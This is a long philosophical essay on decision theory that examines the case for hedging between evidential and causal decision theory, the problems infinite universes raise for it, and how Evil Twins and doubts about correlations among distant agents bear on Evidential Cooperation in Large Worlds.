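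The other problem is what "ought" means here. Philosophers who defend hedging between moral theories often say that the true moral theory determines what a person morally ought to do, while her uncertainty determines what she rationally ought to do. EDT and CDT are already theories of what a person rationally ought to do, so this distinction isn't available to defend hedging between them. One way out is to treat "maximise welfare as EDT recommends" and "maximise welfare as CDT recommends" as rival moral theories. This would work for an altruist, who could then use existing defences of moral hedging, but not for everyone who is unsure about decision theory. Tarsney gives one such defence in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, based on the idea that what is rational for an agent depends on her beliefs about how valuable or choiceworthy her options really are.

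MacAskill and colleagues conclude that it is an open question whether anyone ought to hedge between decision theories. They argue only that if an altruist ought to hedge, she should usually do what EDT recommends.

### Comparing value across theories

Hedging requires a common unit, and finding one is a notorious difficulty in moral uncertainty. Suppose someone can save five people by pushing one off a footbridge. A theory that counts only outcomes favours pushing, and a theory that forbids using people as means opposes it, but neither implies how strong its reasons are compared with the other's.

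MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is much easier for decision theories. EDT and CDT both maximise expected value and differ only in the probabilities they use. A decision theory is about how to act on one's values and beliefs, not about what to value, so MacAskill and colleagues give both theories the same value function, V. For an altruist, V comes from her view of what makes the world better. If she is unsure about that too, V can be an average over the views she takes seriously.

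Some decision theorists derive values from preferences instead of taking them as given. They rely on representation theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if maximising expected value for some V. The philosopher James Joyce proved a general theorem of this kind that covers both EDT and CDT. It starts from what a person prefers, and what she finds more likely, on the supposition that some proposition is true. EDT and CDT treat suppositions differently, but supposing a tautology, which is true whatever happens, makes no difference under either theory. Preferences under that supposition are enough to fix V, so EDT and CDT can use the same V.

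This gives a principled scale for the value of outcomes, but a critic could still deny that it measures the strength of reasons. If EDT is true, an expected gain of one life under EDT might be a weaker or stronger reason to act than the same expected gain under CDT would be if CDT is true. This is possible even though the theories share V, but it is hard to see what would explain the difference.

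Another criticism is that the method is biased towards EDT. A similar worry arises in comparing total utilitarianism, which values the sum of welfare, with average utilitarianism, which values the average. Suppose the two views agree about how much is at stake in a world with one person. In a world with n people, giving everyone one more unit of welfare is then n times as important on the total view, so the total view nearly always prevails. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject the comparison. MacAskill and colleagues answer that the average view can never have the higher stakes under that method, whereas CDT sometimes has higher stakes than EDT under theirs, for example when the altruist has exactly one Evil Twin who faces smaller stakes than she does. But they also argue that such cases are very rare once there are many correlated agents. They have shown that the method doesn't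 favour EDT by definition, but such rare exceptions will do little to reassure someone who dislikes the result.

### When a small credence decides everything

MacAskill and colleagues state the case for hedging on the condition that the credences in the two theories are not very different. The calculation works without that condition, because if K is large enough, any credence in EDT above zero gives the option EDT recommends the higher expected value.

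Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, criticises the general method behind this calculation, in which an agent adds up how strongly each theory supports an option, weighted by her credence in that theory. In his example, a woman has one-third credence in Kantian ethics and two-thirds in utilitarianism, and could tell a lie to avoid a little awkwardness. Kantian ethics assigns 10 to telling the truth and −100 to lying, while utilitarianism assigns 1 and 2. The totals are 4 for the truth and −32 for the lie, so the less likely theory prevails. The same method lets a theory with a minute credence prevail if the stakes are high enough according to that theory, and Baker thinks this makes the method much less plausible than rivals that don't have this implication.

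Baker argues that the obvious remedies fail. One is to put an upper limit on how much can be at stake. This doesn't help someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, because she will have some credence in a theory with no such limit. The remedy looks more promising for the Wager, where EDT and CDT share the altruist's own V, so a limit on V would apply to both. But she would then have to think that saving a life matters less when enough other people are safe elsewhere. Baker rejects this because he thinks the importance of a person's well-being does not depend on how many other people exist.

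Another remedy is to rescale the theories' verdicts so that each theory's verdicts have the same statistical spread. Baker objects that this makes the method insensitive to stakes. His objection clearly applies if an altruist rescales separately for each choice, since the method would then treat the two High-Stakes Predictor cases alike. If she instead rescaled once, across all the choices she might face, she could keep the difference between those cases and still cancel a factor of 1 + K that multiplied every choice under EDT. But she would then have to give a life less weight in the EDT calculation than in the CDT one, which the shared V was meant to prevent.

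Little published work addresses the Wager. In April 2025, PhilArchive, a repository of philosophy papers, listed only two works citing the paper by MacAskill and colleagues: Baker's article and one on infinite value by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson. Neither is mainly a reply to it.

### Whether EDT deserves any credence

An altruist with zero credence in EDT and every similar theory can ignore the Wager, since no value of K can make up for zero credence. Some critics think a single case where EDT is clearly wrong justifies giving it zero credence. They often cite XOR blackmail, in which EDT recommends paying a blackmailer even though paying prevents nothing. This standard is very strict and might leave no theory with any credence, because every decision theory has implications that some people find absurd.

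A different kind of argument against EDT is that it leads people into sure losses. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one, although together they guarantee that she loses money. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) constructs one from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes a sleeper once or twice depending on a coin toss and erases her memory in between. A follower of EDT treats her decision on one waking as evidence of what she does on the other, so she accepts the losing bets. The same thing can happen without memory loss, when two followers of EDT who can't communicate bet from a joint account that both want to maximise.

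The paper suggests that evidentialists might restrict their theory to cases where a choice is evidence about something other than similar choices, because the Dutch book does not seem to work there. This restricted theory would not support the Wager, which depends on treating one's choice as evidence of similar choices by similar agents. Two people trying to maximise the balance of a joint account are much like two Good Twins trying to maximise total welfare.

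Still, such an argument normally lowers a credence without eliminating it. If someone's credence in EDT fell from 10 percent to 0.01 percent, the required K would rise from 0.023 to about 1,135, which is still tiny compared with the values the paper considers possible. To avoid the Wager's conclusion in a large universe, she would need to be more certain that EDT is false than people usually are about disputed questions in philosophy.

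### Infinite universes

In an infinite universe, infinitely many exact duplicates of the altruist may face Moral Newcomb. This would seem to strengthen the Wager, but it runs into the same problem with infinite totals as ECL, since the duplicates save infinitely many lives whether they all take one box or both. *Infinite aggregation and risk* (Wilkinson 2020) points out that when a universe contains infinite amounts of both good and bad, the total is undefined rather than infinite.

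MacAskill and colleagues respond with a rule called Catching Up, from the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. The rule compares two worlds across a series of ever larger regions of space and time centred on the altruist. One world is better than the other if, beyond some size, every region contains more value in that world. When all the duplicates take one box, each saves ten lives instead of one. This saves 45 more lives in a region with five duplicates, 900 more in a region with a hundred, and more in every larger region too.

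That rule compares worlds, but an altruist has to compare acts whose results she doesn't know. For this they use the philosopher Frank Arntzenius's Expected Catching Up, which compares the acts' expected value in each region. As the regions grow, one-boxing's advantage under EDT grows without limit, while two-boxing's advantage under CDT stays at one life. However small her credence in EDT, one-boxing is ahead in every region beyond a certain size. No finite exchange rate between the two theories can change this result, so the choice of a common scale doesn't matter.

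The rule has a serious problem, which MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there are also infinitely many anti-correlated agents, who tend to take both boxes when the altruist takes one. If the universe were rearranged so that all the people those agents could save were closer to her than the people her correlated agents could save, the rule would favour taking both boxes, even though nobody's welfare had changed. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, according to which two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both. But the philosopher Amanda Askell has shown that Pareto, together with some other plausible assumptions, implies that many pairs of infinite worlds cannot be compared at all. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that anyone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept a view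 that supports the Wager.

Wilkinson's *Infinite aggregation* (2020) lends some support to that choice. Wilkinson explains that a theory can hold that a world improves when every region gains value, or that it improves when every person does, but it cannot hold both. He argues that the second option leads to serious problems, including incomparability.

His other 2020 paper, however, raises a problem for Expected Catching Up. In one case, a new energy source would bring a burst of benefits, followed by pollution that slightly harms people forever. The timing of the burst is uncertain. It reaches the first person in line with probability 1/2, the next two people with probability 1/4, the next four with probability 1/8, and so on. Everyone it reaches gains 2 units, and each later group, twice the size of the one before, loses 1 unit in total. So whenever the burst comes, the harm is infinite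 and the benefit finite. Yet every person has a positive expected gain, which is 1 for the first person, 1/4 for each of the next two, 1/16 for each of the next four, and so on.

Wilkinson uses this case to argue against taking expected values location by location. It also counts against Expected Catching Up, because the energy source has positive expected value in every region even though it is certain to make the world worse. He proposes choosing one possible outcome as a baseline, adding up how each of the others differs from it, and taking the expectation of those differences. This method rules out the energy source. The Wager may well still hold under it. If all the Good Twins choose alike, then under EDT taking one box makes the better of two worlds more probable, which is an improvement by Wilkinson's principles, and the worlds differ by infinitely many lives.

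Infinity is a bigger problem for EDT than for CDT. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) defend a principle that nearly all theories of infinite value accept: to compare two outcomes, add up the differences between them at each location, provided the sum is well defined. If an act can predictably change only a finite part of the universe, as when a follower of CDT saves one more life, the agent can ignore the rest. A follower of EDT has to count every difference that her act is evidence for, and there may be infinitely many. The sum is still well defined if those differences all favour one-boxing, but not if infinitely many anti-correlated agents add losses. She then needs a more disputed rule that takes account of where people are.

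Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that evidentialists who accept his assumptions about value and correlation cannot be risk-averse in moral decisions. A cautious person might prefer to save one life for certain rather than take a 1/37 chance of saving 38, even though the gamble saves slightly more lives on average. If she values an outcome at the square root of the number of lives saved, the certain option scores 1 and the gamble only about 0.17. But under EDT, her choosing the gamble is evidence that many distant agents gamble too. If a thousand of them take independent gambles, the total becomes predictable enough for her to prefer gambling. With infinitely many, Wilkinson argues, gambling is guaranteed to produce the better world. He compares the worlds using a rule similar to Catching Up, except that it has to give the same answer wherever the regions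 are centred. He allows that someone who finds his conclusion absurd could treat it as an argument against EDT.

This doesn't remove the risk in the Wager itself. The thousand gambles average out because they are independent, but if EDT is false, it is false for every agent at once. So an altruist who dislikes long odds could still refuse to stake a life on a theory she thinks is probably wrong.

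Some ways of calculating with infinite numbers do allow one infinite total to be larger than another. Baker discusses one that uses "surreal" numbers, and notes that any ordinary probability of an infinite gain still outweighs every finite gain. So in an infinite universe, any ordinary credence in EDT is enough to decide the altruist's choice. This is true even in High-Stakes Predictor II, if infinitely many Good Twins face it and the predictor is perfect. Taking one box is then evidence of infinitely many extra sticks of gum, which outweigh the million lives at stake under CDT. Under the Wager, the altruist should therefore take one box, although the intuition that one should take both was part of the case for hedging.

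## Similar agents with opposite values

The case for the Wager has so far assumed that there are no Evil Twins, correlated agents who want roughly the opposite of what the altruist wants. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with one Evil Twin. An altruist can take both of two boxes or only box B, and she gives whatever she takes to an effective charity. Box A holds $10,000. Box B holds $20,000 if a 99 percent accurate predictor expected her to take only box B, and nothing otherwise. Her Evil Twin faces the same choice with half as much money in the boxes, and he always chooses as she does. He gives his money to an anti-charity, where each dollar undoes a dollar's worth of the charity's work.

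CDT favours taking both boxes by $10,000, with or without the twin. Under EDT, the expected donations from her own boxes are

- One box: 0.99 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $19,800
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $30,000 = $10,200

Without the twin, EDT would favour one box by $9,600. But if she takes one box, so does her twin, and the anti-charity can expect $4,800 more, which cuts the advantage to $4,800. If his boxes held as much as hers, EDT would be indifferent.

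In Moral Newcomb, an Evil Twin's boxes might hold doses of a poison instead of a cure. Each Evil Twin who takes one box then kills 8.8 people in expectation, as many as a Good Twin saves by taking one box. The net correlation K is therefore positive if Good Twins outnumber Evil Twins and negative if they are outnumbered. An altruist who cannot tell which group is larger may have no reason to think that the stakes are higher under EDT.

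### Agents who choose the opposite

Anti-correlated agents, who tend to choose the opposite of what the altruist does, are another complication. They can have any values, so there are four cases. The table shows how she should expect such an agent to affect her goals, given that she takes one box.

| | Roughly her values | Roughly the opposite values |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to choose as she does | Better (Good Twin) | Worse (Evil Twin) |
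| Tends to choose the opposite | Worse | Better |

MacAskill and colleagues assume that correlated agents far outnumber anti-correlated ones. They call this a standard inductive inference for anyone who has no reason to think she is special. In a supporting example from Oesterheld, someone thinks that about 0.1 percent of the evolved agents who have considered ECL decide to cooperate, and then learns that one agent, picked at random, cooperates. She would naturally raise her estimate a little. If that agent were anti-correlated with the rest, she would have to lower it, which seems odd given how little anyone knows about the other agents. Oesterheld accepts that a few eccentrics may reason as she does and then do the opposite, but he doubts that evolution would produce many of them.

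Oesterheld thinks an agent would fail if it tried to become anti-correlated with the others so that its own defection would go with their cooperation. The agent would apparently have to find out what the others do and then do the opposite, which would bind it to cooperate whenever they defect. It couldn't adopt this rule and then defect regardless, just as someone who promises to name the hundredth digit of π can't make that digit a 6 by saying "6". If the agent were already correlated with the others, its attempt would also be evidence that they were trying the same thing.

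These points and the limit on negative covariance are fairly good reasons to ignore anti-correlated agents. They don't apply to Evil Twins, who make the same choices as the altruist.

### An unknown majority

The objection from Evil Twins starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goals. Oesterheld's defence of ECL relies on a similar claim about decision theories and values. But if the same way of reasoning can serve any goal, it can also serve goals opposite to the altruist's. Agents who reason badly tend not to survive, so the agents that exist probably reason somewhat like the altruist. It is much less clear why survival would favour her values over their opposite.

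This holds even if she doesn't believe the two groups are exactly equal, as long as her credence is symmetric. For every number n, she must think Good Twins are as likely to outnumber Evil Twins by n as the reverse. The expected value of K is then zero, so under EDT only her own boxes matter to her choice. This resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager, which a later section discusses.

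MacAskill and colleagues accept that if correlated and anti-correlated agents balanced exactly, EDT would be indifferent and CDT would determine the decision, but they say such a balance would be "a rather striking coincidence". They add that if there are enough Evil Twins, the stakes are again higher under EDT, which then recommends taking both boxes.

An exact balance between Good Twins and Evil Twins would be surprising. If a fair coin toss had made each of a million agents one or the other, the probability of a tie would be below one in a thousand, and the larger group would typically be ahead by about 800. With d = 0.01, K would then be about 8 or about −8, and either would be enough to outweigh CDT at 10 percent credence in EDT. But the altruist has no evidence about which sign K has, so its expected value for her is zero, even though the actual sign is already fixed.

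EDT uses the altruist's own credences, so a majority that only a better-informed observer could identify adds nothing to her expected value. MacAskill and colleagues also say that anyone who doubts that correlated agents outnumber anti-correlated ones should believe that there are many more anti-correlated ones. This does not follow, because she can be sure that the numbers differ and still think each group equally likely to be larger.

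### A million correlated agents

Suppose the altruist knows that there are a million correlated agents, with d = 0.01 for each, and that they split 51 to 49. She doesn't know which group is the larger. If there are 510,000 Good Twins, K is 20,000 × 0.01 = 200, and if there are 510,000 Evil Twins, K is −200. Where p is her credence that Good Twins are the majority,

expected K = 200p − 200(1 − p) = 200(2p − 1)

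At 10 percent credence in EDT, she compares 0.1 × 8.8 × (1 + K) for one box with 0.9 for both.

| p | Expected K | In favour of one box | In favour of both | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | +0.4 | 1.23 | 0.90 | One box |
| 0.500 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.90 | Both boxes |
| 0.499 | −0.4 | 0.53 | 0.90 | Both boxes |

Her decision depends on the third decimal place of p. The verdict changes even closer to one half, at about 0.50006, or about 0.50000006 with a billion agents and the same split. Adding agents, which was supposed to make the Wager more secure, also makes the verdict more sensitive to p, a credence hardly anyone could state to three decimal places. If p is below 0.4975, K is below −1 and even someone certain of EDT should take both boxes.

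If her credence in EDT is lower, she needs to be more confident that Good Twins are the majority. At 1 percent credence she needs p above 0.526, and at 0.1 percent above 0.78. At 0.01 percent no value of p is enough, because K would have to be about 1,135 but cannot be more than 200.

The difficulty remains in an infinite universe. Under Expected Catching Up, one-boxing's advantage grows without limit only if she expects more Good Twins than Evil Twins in the larger regions. If her credence is symmetric in every region, the advantage stays at 8.8 lives as the regions grow.

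### Looking for evidence first

A defender of the Wager can answer that the altruist has a third option, finding out who is in the majority before she chooses. Suppose p is 0.5. Under EDT alone, taking one box is better by 8.8 lives. But if Evil Twins are really the majority, K is −200 and taking both boxes would be better by 8.8 × 199, or about 1,751 lives. There is an even chance of this, so the information seems to be worth about 876 lives under EDT. The stakes under EDT would then be high after all, but for the decision to do the research.

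This overlooks that the twins would do the same research. Suppose Good Twins turn out to be the majority. The altruist learns that most of these agents share her values, and each Evil Twin learns that most of them oppose his. He now knows that the Good Twins' situation differs from his, so his taking both boxes would no longer be evidence that they will do the same and save fewer lives. The only agents still correlated with him are other Evil Twins, and he wants them to take one box. So everyone takes one box. The same thing happens if Evil Twins are the majority, and the altruist then can't use her discovery against them. She can hope for good news from the research and fear bad news, but at p = 0.5 these balance, so the 876 lives disappear from the calculation.

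Once the research is done, each agent is correlated only with agents who share its values. For the altruist, K is then 510,000 × 0.01 = 5,100 if her side is the majority and 490,000 × 0.01 = 4,900 if it is not. Either value is enough to make her take one box even at 0.01 percent credence in EDT. Hardly anyone's credence will stay at exactly 0.5 for long, so, oddly, any stray piece of evidence might have the same effect, and everyone would eventually take one box.

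The research doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it gives each agent the right answer 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, and that only agents with the same answer remain correlated. The altruist hears that her side is the majority. If this is true, 459,000 Good Twins and 49,000 Evil Twins have heard the same about their own sides, so K is 4,100. If it is false, the numbers are reversed and K is −4,100. Her expected K is 0.9 × 4,100 − 0.1 × 4,100 = 3,280.

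There are two good reasons to distrust this result. First, it assumes that two agents with opposite values stay correlated, but that a small difference in what they have learned removes the correlation entirely. If correlations were that fragile, a million agents in different places with different evidence would hardly be correlated at all. Second, the result depends on the altruist choosing after she has heard the answer. If she is updateless, her Evil Twins would also adopt the policy "do the research, then take one box", so she has to count them again and her expected K goes back to zero.

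### Reasons to expect more Good Twins

The simpler way to save the Wager is to deny that p is 0.5. The altruist knows of at least one agent, herself, who has her values and decides as she does, and she doesn't know for certain of any with the opposite values. If she treats herself as a random draw from the correlated agents, and initially considers a Good majority and an Evil majority equally likely, her credence in a Good majority rises to 0.51/(0.51 + 0.49) = 0.51. The expected K is then 4, which is enough for the Wager to work at 10 percent credence in EDT but not at 1 percent.

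However, an Evil Twin can reason in the same way. He also knows of one agent with his values, so he concludes that agents who share them are probably the majority. Both sides then expect to gain if everyone takes one box, although whatever one side gains the other loses. The inference is defensible, since 51 percent of the agents who make it will be right. But it is disputed whether anyone should update on her own existence like this, and someone who does so and also counts her twins' choices may be counting the same fact twice. In another context, Oesterheld warns against assuming that one's own value system is more common than others, since it has no privileged position.

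Another reason is that values and ways of deciding may be linked in practice, as Oesterheld allows. For example, people who care about knowledge and think in terms of utility functions may be quicker to accept acausal arguments. If the altruist's values helped to shape how she decides, agents who share her values should also decide more like her. The formula for K uses the same d for both kinds of twin, but d might then be higher for Good Twins. Suppose there are 500,000 of each, with d = 0.0101 for Good Twins and 0.0100 for Evil Twins. K is then 5,050 − 5,000 = 50. Evil Twins can reason the same way about each other, and this time both sides can be right, because each agent's decision is slightly better evidence about agents who share its values.

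This reply fits badly with ECL, which needs strong correlations between agents with different values. Oesterheld thinks the link between values and decision procedures is very unlikely to be strong enough to weaken ECL much. A weak link would be enough for the reply to work, but nobody has measured the link, and Oesterheld gives no figure for it.

The argument from evolution supports altruists better than it supports agents with the opposite values. An agent who wanted everyone to die of disease would conclude, from thinking about how minds evolve, that few others agreed with him. Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many evolved agents elsewhere care about satisfying the preferences of at least some others, such as those who can return a favour. It would be strange if evolved agents split evenly on a question like whether happiness is better than suffering, but an even split is quite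 plausible for more local preferences. Oesterheld's examples are Marxism, the United States and Islam, each of which many people like and many others dislike. So an altruist who aims to save lives can expect more Good Twins than Evil Twins among evolved agents, while someone with a narrower cause has less reason to.

If this argument is right, the 51 to 49 split is also too pessimistic. Suppose a Good majority would be 90 to 10 and an Evil majority only 51 to 49. K would then be 8,000 with a Good majority and −200 with an Evil one. Even with p at 0.1, her expected K would be 0.1 × 8,000 − 0.9 × 200 = 620, which is enough at 0.1 percent credence in EDT. Her expected K can therefore depend more on the likely size of each majority than on which majority is likelier.

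By the same reasoning, a small chance of a very large Evil majority could outweigh everything else, and evolution gives little evidence about minds that did not evolve. MacAskill and colleagues also cite an estimate by Bostrom that the future could hold 10^54 years of life if most of it is digital, far more than Earth alone could sustain. On that estimate, most of the agents who matter to the Wager could be artificial. Some might have goals unrelated to the altruist's but still do great damage by her standards. She should then count them with the Evil Twins, even though their goals aren't the opposite of hers.

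There are also some reasons for optimism about artificial minds. People may succeed in giving them human values, and it is hard to see why anyone would build large numbers with the opposite values, except perhaps for extortion. A very powerful system might also rarely face a Newcomb problem, because another agent would have to be able to predict it, though it could create weaker agents that do face such problems. Neither these points nor the case for p = 0.5 amounts to an estimate. That case relies on the thought that digital minds might turn out very strange, which gives no reason to expect more Evil Twins than Good ones among them. The lean towards Good Twins is therefore supported by arguments about evolved agents, but it is mostly an assumption for the artificial minds that might outnumber them.

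## Finding out which agents are correlated with us and what they want

The values of d used so far, such as 0.01 and 0.02, were chosen for illustration. An altruist who wanted to act on these arguments would need a realistic value. Since she can never observe the other agent, she can only argue that it probably reasons somewhat as she does and so will probably reach the same answer. She then has to estimate d from this rough similarity. If she wants to practise ECL by helping such agents, she also has to work out what they want.

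### Disagreements that no observation settles

Suppose two people who accept EDT and have the same altruistic goal are considering spending 1 unit on something neither cares about, because doing so would be evidence that a distant agent spends a little on their goal. They agree that the agent's help would be worth 3 units. The first person thinks the agent is 90 percent likely to help if they spend the unit and 30 percent likely if they don't. The difference, d, is 0.6, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8. The second person puts the two probabilities at 50 and 45 percent, so d is 0.05 and the expected loss is 0.85.

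Each of them has made two conditional predictions, and at most one of the two conditions will come true. If they go ahead, then even with a perfect view of the distant agent, they would see only what it does given that they went ahead. They couldn't see what it would have done otherwise, so they couldn't measure d, which is the difference between the two. If the agent is beyond the visible universe, they can't check either prediction.

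It is also unclear what the unchecked prediction is about. If the agent's choice is the output of a fixed process of reasoning, then whether the agent helps is already settled, like a digit of π that nobody has calculated. Someone who calculated the answer would learn nothing more about it from her own choice, so her d would be zero. The correlation lasts only while she doesn't know the answer, and its strength depends on exactly what she doesn't know. We can use physics to work out what would have followed if a coin had landed the other way up, but supposing that a fixed calculation had given a different result is contradictory, so there is no similar mathematical answer.

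Two very capable reasoners could therefore agree on every checkable fact and still disagree about d. In this sense, evidential correlations are subjective. People can partly test their rules of thumb for judging whether two ways of thinking will reach the same answer, because the same rules also produce predictions that come true or fail. But each decision tests only one of the many conditional guesses behind it, so reasoners may continue to disagree about the untested ones.

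This can make them miss a deal that both would have liked. Suppose Alice and Bob can read each other's programs but can't calculate what the programs will do. Alice considers binding herself to cooperate, but judges that Bob would respond badly and decides against it. Bob had judged that he would respond well. Since Alice never binds herself, neither of them finds out who was right, and they may miss the next deal in the same way.

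There are several ways they might try to settle the matter:

- **Averaging their estimates.** They would need to know whose estimate deserves more weight, and neither has a record of being right about such numbers.
- **Talking.** Alice might announce that she will cooperate if Bob says "yes". Bob then knows that her program produces this sentence, but he still has to judge what it would do if he said "yes".
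- **Relying on proofs.** Some programs cooperate when they can prove certain facts about each other. But Alice would have to decide whether to adopt such a program, and this depends on another guess about how Bob would respond.
- **Experimenting.** Alice could occasionally cooperate at random and see what happens. This might get them out of a bad pattern, but it might also disrupt a good one.
- **Comparing methods.** Each could apply her or his rules of thumb to many questions that do have checkable answers, such as what other programs do. They could then trust the rules that did best, or pool all their rules and evidence from the start.

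The two altruists can't talk to the distant agent or watch how it reacts to an experiment, so their best option is probably to compare their own methods with each other. This assumes that a method that does well on questions they can check also does well on ones they can't. The assumption is reasonable for an exact copy, where almost any method gives a d close to 1, but much weaker for an alien that shares only a few of their habits of thought, and most of the agents relevant to ECL may be like that alien. Capable reasoners everywhere might end up with similar methods because the same methods predict the world well, but nobody knows how closely they would agree.

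### Shared origins and shared values

Even someone who was confident about d would not know whom to help. This is the main concern of Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, written in June 2023. "Cause prio" is short for the choice of which problems to work on. Buhler accepts that in theory everyone should practise ECL, and argues that in practice it gives people no reason to change what they do. (He published the piece later, with a warning that it does not necessarily reflect his current views.)

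He says ECL makes a difference only if a person meets three conditions. She must have a fair number of correlated agents with values different from hers, be able to find out what those values are and how common each is, and know of acts that serve a compromise with them better than pursuing her own goals would. He concentrates on the second condition and argues in four steps that nobody meets it.

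1. Two agents' choices are correlated only if they have compatible decision theories, process evidence in similar ways and have seen similar evidence.
2. Agents who are alike in all these respects are mostly alike because they share an origin, such as the same genes, experiences or mental architecture.
3. A shared origin also shapes what agents value.
4. So the agents correlated with a person are not a representative sample of all the agents willing to cooperate. They either roughly share her values or have values she can't predict.

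Finding out which agents are correlated with us is harder than it looks, because accepting the same decision theory is not enough to make agents correlated. Buhler points out that a person may respond differently to the same fact depending on her mood or who tells her. On an ambitious day, Buhler might work through the conditions for correlation and estimate whether another agent meets them. On another day, he might decide that the question isn't worth the time, and defect. So he may not be correlated even with a slightly different version of himself.

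He supports the second step with a thought experiment. Alice, who has just had lunch, plays a prisoner's dilemma against two opponents. One is Alice before lunch, and the other is a randomly chosen believer in acausal cooperation from elsewhere in the universe, who shares no common origin with her. Almost anyone would bet that the first is more likely to be correlated with her. He compares this to biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related and only occasionally evolved the same features separately.

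Buhler considers two ways around the conclusion and doubts that either works. The first is that the correlated agents with different values might be representative of cooperators in general, even if the whole correlated group is not. He replies that those agents must also have arrived at Alice's way of deciding by one of a few narrow routes, and it would be surprising if agents with every set of values were equally likely to take them. The second is that Alice could study the routes and predict which values go with each. He thinks this would take enormously detailed simulations, and the resources they used would probably be worth more than any gain from cooperating.

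He therefore recommends a "no-big-deal prior". By default, Alice should assume that she best serves the compromise by doing what she would have done if she had never heard of ECL. Anyone who wants her to change course has to provide the evidence. If she acts on a poor guess instead, she is more likely to be a "sucker", who gives something up for nothing, than to gain from cooperation.

The earlier example with 1,000 agents shows why the guess matters. At d = 0.02, the altruist gave up 10 units and expected 20 in return. But this assumed that the others correctly identify her values as ones to help. If each of them manages this with probability w, and their help is otherwise useless to her, the expected net gain is

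1,000 × 0.02 × w − 10 = 20w − 10

so w has to be above 0.5. She has no reason to think that they are better at guessing her values than she is at guessing theirs. If she thinks her own guess would probably be wrong, she should expect theirs to be wrong too.

The second step of the argument has a weakness. Agents beyond the visible universe share no ancestors or upbringing with Alice, so any resemblance to her arose separately, and the comparison with related animals doesn't apply. The step can be restated in terms of similar histories, since a distant being whose life closely matched Alice's would presumably share both her way of deciding and her values. But even if a near-copy is a million times as likely as an unrelated reasoner to be correlated with Alice, most of the agents correlated with her are still unrelated if unrelated reasoners outnumber near-copies by more than a million to one.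 The lunch test compares one opponent with one other, so it can't show which group supplies more correlated agents overall. Buhler himself allows that the potential gains might be fairly large if the total number of correlated agents is enormous, even if only a tiny share of them have different values.

He also treats correlation as all or nothing, to keep things simple. Alice's d with another agent is then just her credence that the two are linked. A companion document, *Appendix*, sets out how to calculate whether Alice should cooperate with one other player, Bob, when she is unsure about the link. With Hofstadter's payoffs, and a 50 percent chance that Bob cooperates if they are not linked, her credence d gives

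- Cooperate: $3 × (0.5 + 0.5d) = $1.50 + $1.50d
- Defect: $5 × (0.5 − 0.5d) + $1 × (0.5 + 0.5d) = $3 − $2d

Alice should cooperate if d is above about 0.43. Fragile links would rarely reach that level, so the argument is strong when there is only one other player. It is weaker in a large universe, where many small values of d can add up. A large universe doesn't weaken his point about unknown values, because adding more agents with unpredictable values doesn't tell her how to help any of them.

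### Stronger links to agents with the same values

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, also doubts that ECL should affect what humans or early AI systems do, and thinks the same probably holds for advanced superintelligences. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents should plausibly expect to be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

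If that is right, the sums for ECL change considerably. Suppose 1,000 correlated agents have different values, and each would add 1 unit to the altruist's goals by cooperating. Ten more share her values, and each of them gives up 10 units of those goals by cooperating, as she does herself. If d is 0.05 for everyone, her cooperation is worth

1,000 × 0.05 × 1 − 10 × 0.05 × 10 − 10 = 50 − 5 − 10 = +35

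If d is still 0.05 for the 1,000 but 0.5 for the ten, it is worth

50 − 10 × 0.5 × 10 − 10 = 50 − 50 − 10 = −10

The ten agents most like her are now enough to make cooperation a mistake. Making both groups larger doesn't help, because the gains and losses grow together. The same pattern would strengthen the Wager, as we saw in the last section.

An agent's estimate of d depends on what she takes as given. *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, a thread of notes on LessWrong, describes a version of EDT for agents who think of themselves as physical beings rather than as algorithms. Such an agent asks what she should expect given that her brain goes through the process she calls deciding to do X, and given everything else she knows, including her own reasoning about the decision. Evidentialists commonly deal with the smoking lesion in this way. If a person already knows that she wants to smoke,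 smoking gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion.

The same move could weaken links between distant agents. An altruist who has worked through the case for ECL already knows how someone like her responds to it, and may have revised her view of the others accordingly. Her final act is then evidence only about what she still didn't know. An agent with other values will have weighed different considerations, so it may not be uncertain about the same things. The others might still be unsure about the same last step, so this doesn't prove that d is small, but a general resemblance between two minds is not enough to establish that d is high.

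### Committing to a general policy

Defenders of ECL reply that agents in very different circumstances may still face the same choice if it is described generally enough. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to common objections, Nguyen and Aldred (2024) accept that the details differ. One civilisation might be able to pay $1 to give a second civilisation $10, while the second can transfer any amount. The two civilisations may also disagree about what counts as doing nothing. If an agent can give a stranger $1 at no cost, the stranger may see that dollar as the starting point, while the agent sees it as a gift. According to unpublished work that Nguyen and Aldred mention, this problem is serious enough to make ECL irrelevant.

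They disagree with that verdict, mainly because they are optimistic about an agent committing itself, from now on, to doing its best for the combined values of the agents with which it practises ECL. They think that this commitment is possible, that it would occur naturally to many kinds of agents, and that all of these agents are in a reasonably similar position when deciding whether to make it. If so, an altruist who commits herself has evidence that others do too, even if their later opportunities are very different.

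One objection to this is that intending to do something later doesn't make one's later self do it. Suppose the altruist makes the commitment, and next year finds a chance to help other values in a way that would set back her own. If she can still choose, her choice then is evidence about what agents facing a similar concrete decision do. It may not be evidence about who made the general commitment this year, because she already knows that she made it. She could try to bind herself in cruder ways, for example by spending time among people with different values until she cares more about what they want. But the more specific the method, the fewer distant agents are deciding whether to use it. She would also be changing her values because of an argument she might later reject.

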